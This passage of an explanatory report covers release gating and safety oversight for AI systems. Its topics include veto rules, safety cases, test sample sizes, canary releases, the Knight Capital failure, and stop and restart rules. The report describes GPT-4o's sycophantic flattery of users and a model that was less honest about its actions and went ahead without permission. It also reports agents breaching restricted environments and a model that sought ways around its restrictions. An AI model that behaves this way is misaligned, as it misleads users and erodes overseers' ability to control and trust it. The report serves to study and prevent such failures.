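| The interval extends beyond one point | The team tests 5,000 more requests, once, and keeps the 16-bit copy if the result is still unclear |
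| Nobody can say which build a check used | The check counts as failed |
| A tester thinks the replies have got worse but can't say how | The release waits two days while two colleagues read 100 replies without knowing which version wrote them |

The word "once" matters in the third row because a team that keeps adding requests until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad version by luck.

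The association also has to name the people who can refuse a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. On that wording, the leadership can overrule the specialists. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a stronger arrangement for training runs. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each run, and any one could veto it. The managers in charge of the run would have its safety counted in their performance reviews.

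Giving each reviewer a veto stops more bad releases than a majority vote does, but also more good ones. Suppose three reviewers, judging independently, each recognise 60 percent of bad releases and wrongly object to 10 percent of good ones. If any one of them can block a release, they stop 94 percent of the bad releases and 27 percent of the good ones. If two must object to block it, they stop 65 percent of the bad and 3 percent of the good. Individual vetoes suit releases that could do lasting harm, where a needless delay would do much less harm. The benefit shrinks if the reviewers all read the same summary, because they will then tend to miss the same things.

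### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not stop the update before release.

Before the release, the company ran automated evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, and safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people. The automated evaluations looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the new version, but some of the experienced staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

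OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and had not asked the testers to look for it. A few people were uneasy, but the company went ahead with the release because the numbers were favourable. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test's measures included the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had added the same kind of clicks to OpenAI's training signals. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If so, training pushed the model towards behaviour that would score well in the test, and adding users would only have made the measure of their approval more precise. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

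By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt was also an emergency configuration change, and OpenAI does not say how it tested the prompt.

Afterwards the company promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even when A/B results looked good. The company also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give interactive testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

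OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so the case for listening to them this time may look stronger in hindsight than it did then. A team that stopped for every such feeling might release very little. A short wait, as in the last row of the association's table, disrupts a release less than a veto and gives someone time to devise a test for the concern. Here, a colleague might have asked the new and old versions to comment on the same bad business plan.

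In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model because of its behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to continue without asking permission. Holding it back fits the promise to let behaviour block a release. But the model had done poorly on OpenAI's own alignment tests, so we cannot tell from this decision what the company would do if the scores were good and only the testers were worried.

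### Checklists and safety cases

A team can complete every item on a checklist without establishing that the system as a whole is safe enough. A safety case must show this directly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Six British industries already use them, according to *Safety Cases* (2024), which explains how AI developers could write their own.

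On a checklist, the association's rule on wrong tenancies might read "wrong tenancies: within one point of March". In a safety case, the team would claim that the June assistant opens the wrong tenancy at most one percentage point more often than the March one, and give the 5,000 stored requests as evidence. The team would also state the sameness premise, here that June's tenants write much as earlier tenants did, so that readers could dispute it. If the association then took over a block of flats where most people write in Polish, a reader could see that the premise had failed, although every tick on the checklist was still true.

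Checklists are short enough to complete for every weekly patch, and different people can complete them in the same way. They also catch slips, such as a wrong temperature setting, that a long argument might omit. A safety case takes more time and skill, and its authors usually want the system released, so they may look only for reasons to believe it is safe.

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the official Nimrod Review (2009) quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers. A better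 safety case would have prevented the loss, according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

The review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the finding that a significant proportion of the defence ministry's safety cases, not just the Nimrod's, had faults such as excessive length, obscure language and a failure to concentrate on the major hazards. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" and listed other faults, including too little input from the people who operated the aircraft and audits that examined only the process.

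Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", which would at least start the people writing them looking for danger. The MAA, the UK's military air safety regulator, still uses safety cases, and its manual, *MASSC*, has a chapter on the pitfalls he identified. Wilkinson, replying to criticism of safety cases by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that they make operators take much more responsibility for managing risk than she implies. There is little good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, and *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020) treats the question as open.

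Surgical checklists had the same weakness, since hospitals could report near-perfect use without doing every check. An organisation gains little by replacing one routine document with a longer one. It can instead use a short safety case to work out which assumptions matter and a checklist to confirm on the day of release that they still hold. Someone with no stake in the release should then look for flaws in the safety case.

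### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which a developer would write a structured safety argument before a frontier model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A training run still resembles a release in that a model that can use tools may do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

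The proposed document would describe how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. It would also record dissenting views, approvals, the remaining risks, and how to pause the run or return to an earlier version. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

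Thezvi welcomes the plan but doubts that a developer could complete every item and have a sufficient argument for a very capable model. He also worries that listing risks one by one can leave out the one that matters, which is the Nimrod problem again. Outside readers can partly remedy this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will test specific claims, such as that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. He considers the assessors' access weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

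### How many cases a decision needs

Whatever form the argument takes, it depends on numbers, and small tests support weaker claims than people often expect. If a team runs a system 300 times without a failure, the $3/n$ rule from the write-access example puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 1 percent. The rule comes from finding the rate $p$ at which 300 clean runs would happen only 5 percent of the time:

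$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

At the association's 2,000 requests a month, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 20 failures. The bound applies only to the configuration that the team ran. If the team divided the 300 runs equally among three configurations, the bound for each is about 3 percent. Repeating one prompt 300 times doesn't count as testing 300 cases.

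Detecting a loss of quality usually takes more cases. To compare an old version that succeeds at a rate $p_1$ with a new one that succeeds at a rate $p_2$, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases in each group. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The old version succeeds 90 percent of the time in every row below.

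| Success rate of the new version | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 30 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 680 |
| 87% | about 1,770 |
| 89% | about 14,700 |
| 89.76% | about 248,000 |

The last row covers a fault that affects only 0.8 percent of requests, the share that Anthropic's misrouting fault affected at first. If success on those requests falls from 90 to 60 percent, the overall rate falls by $0.008 \times 30 = 0.24$ percentage points. Detecting a drop that small would take about a quarter of a million answers per group, too many to mark by hand, so in practice a fault like this will not show up in the average.

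These numbers apply to independent cases. Requests from the same person tend to resemble each other, so each one is less informative. If everyone sends ten requests and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as many requests, or about 3,360 instead of 1,770.

### What a canary release can detect

A canary release limits how many users meet a fault and, unlike a shadow run, shows how people react to the system's answers.

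Suppose a company handles a million requests a day and sends 1 percent of them, or 10,000, to the new version as canary requests. It would need 1,770 of these to detect a fall from 90 to 87 percent, which would take about four hours if it can judge each answer automatically. It would need 25 days to detect the fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests.

The company could find that fault within the first day by splitting the results by configuration. About 80 of the 10,000 canary requests would go to the faulty servers, and only about 48 of those would succeed, instead of the expected 72. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap, yet the overall success rate would still be close to 90 percent. To split the results, the company has to record the server, number format and settings used for each request.

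When a team splits results into slices, some slices will look bad by chance. Checking results repeatedly as they accumulate also makes false alarms more likely, and ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of one from 5 to about 19 percent. A team can require a bigger difference before it acts, or pause the canary and check the suspicious slice on new requests. Pausing a canary inconveniences few people, so a fairly sensitive alarm is reasonable.

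The association has far fewer requests. If it gave the new assistant 5 percent of them, it would collect 100 a month, enough to detect a fall from 90 to about 75 percent. Collecting 1,770 would take almost a year and a half. The canary can reveal crashes, malformed bookings and very bad replies, but it can't confirm that quality has stayed within three points, so the association has to use the stored requests to check that.

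Even with plenty of traffic, a canary can miss a fault that appears only after long use, when every copy of the system is busy, or in a later season. It also tracks only the metrics its operators chose. OpenAI's A/B test, for example, gave a small group of users the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its general release, and the results supported releasing it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A small share of the machines can also cause much of the damage. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of old code on one of eight servers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

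The servers ran a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

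In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code replaced an older function called Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker in an order that tells the software which function to run. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. Installing in stages did not reveal it, because no orders that would use the new code arrived until the exchange's programme began on 1 August.

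From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The program made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

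While the trading continued, staff tried to find the cause on the live system. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That brought back Power Peg on those servers too, and because flagged orders were still arriving, the problem got worse.

The rollback failed because it restored only part of the old configuration. Before August, the old code was harmless because no orders carried the flag. Knight had never tested the old code with the new orders, and that combination was already causing losses on the eighth server. Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the losses even without a diagnosis, but the SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to do that.

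Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that blocked orders. If it had, the limit could have stopped the trading automatically. Over the 45 minutes, Knight built up long and short positions totaling about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million per second. At that average rate, it would have passed the limit in about a second.

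Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It made some changes to that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only that exact problem, without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

The association can apply this on a small scale. One script can compare the build number on every machine before the release and stop the release if any differ. Another can block new bookings if the assistant has made more in an hour than tenants have requested. The team should also rehearse going back to the March version with June's data. The March version cannot read the booking calendar, so if the new assistant has already booked 40 plumber visits, the old one may tell the tenants expecting them that nobody is coming.

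### Deciding when to stop

Knight's staff kept the system running while they looked for the fault, whereas OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 makes stopping the default. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

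Knight's entire loss took less than an hour, so a time limit should depend on how fast damage can build up. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each project's shutdown procedure. Someone still has to give the instruction. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that during an incident in September, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

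### Conditions for starting again

After a pause, a developer has to decide again whether to release the system, often under more pressure than the first time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. The company had given some employees monitored access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after finding that the model sometimes kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up, which existing tests had not revealed.

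Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI turned the earlier failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention since.

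This is a reasonable model for a restart, because OpenAI tested the repair against the failures that had caused the pause and then resumed at a small stage. The evidence is limited, because the replays were few and did not always reproduce the model's behaviour, OpenAI judged the severity itself, and it published no figures. A safeguard built from known failures may also work better against those failures than against new ones.

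OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in steps and fixing problems as they appear. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework before he left the company, thinks this is no longer enough for increasingly powerful AI. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his view that AI laboratories should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. The disagreement is about whether people will be able to undo the first serious failure at a limited stage. The association could correct a badly worded reply to a tenant but could not undo the disclosure of every tenant's address, so it should test access to personal data fully before any stage that involves real tenants.

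The association should write its conditions for resuming when it writes its rules for stopping, much as the UK AI Security Institute named the changes it would make before restarting its tests. Staff should be able to reproduce the fault in a test copy, and a new test should fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. Since the repair creates a new configuration, the team should compare it with the March record and repeat every check that the repair could affect. Someone who did not write the repair should approve the restart, which should begin with the smallest group of tenants, even if the assistant was serving all of them when it stopped.
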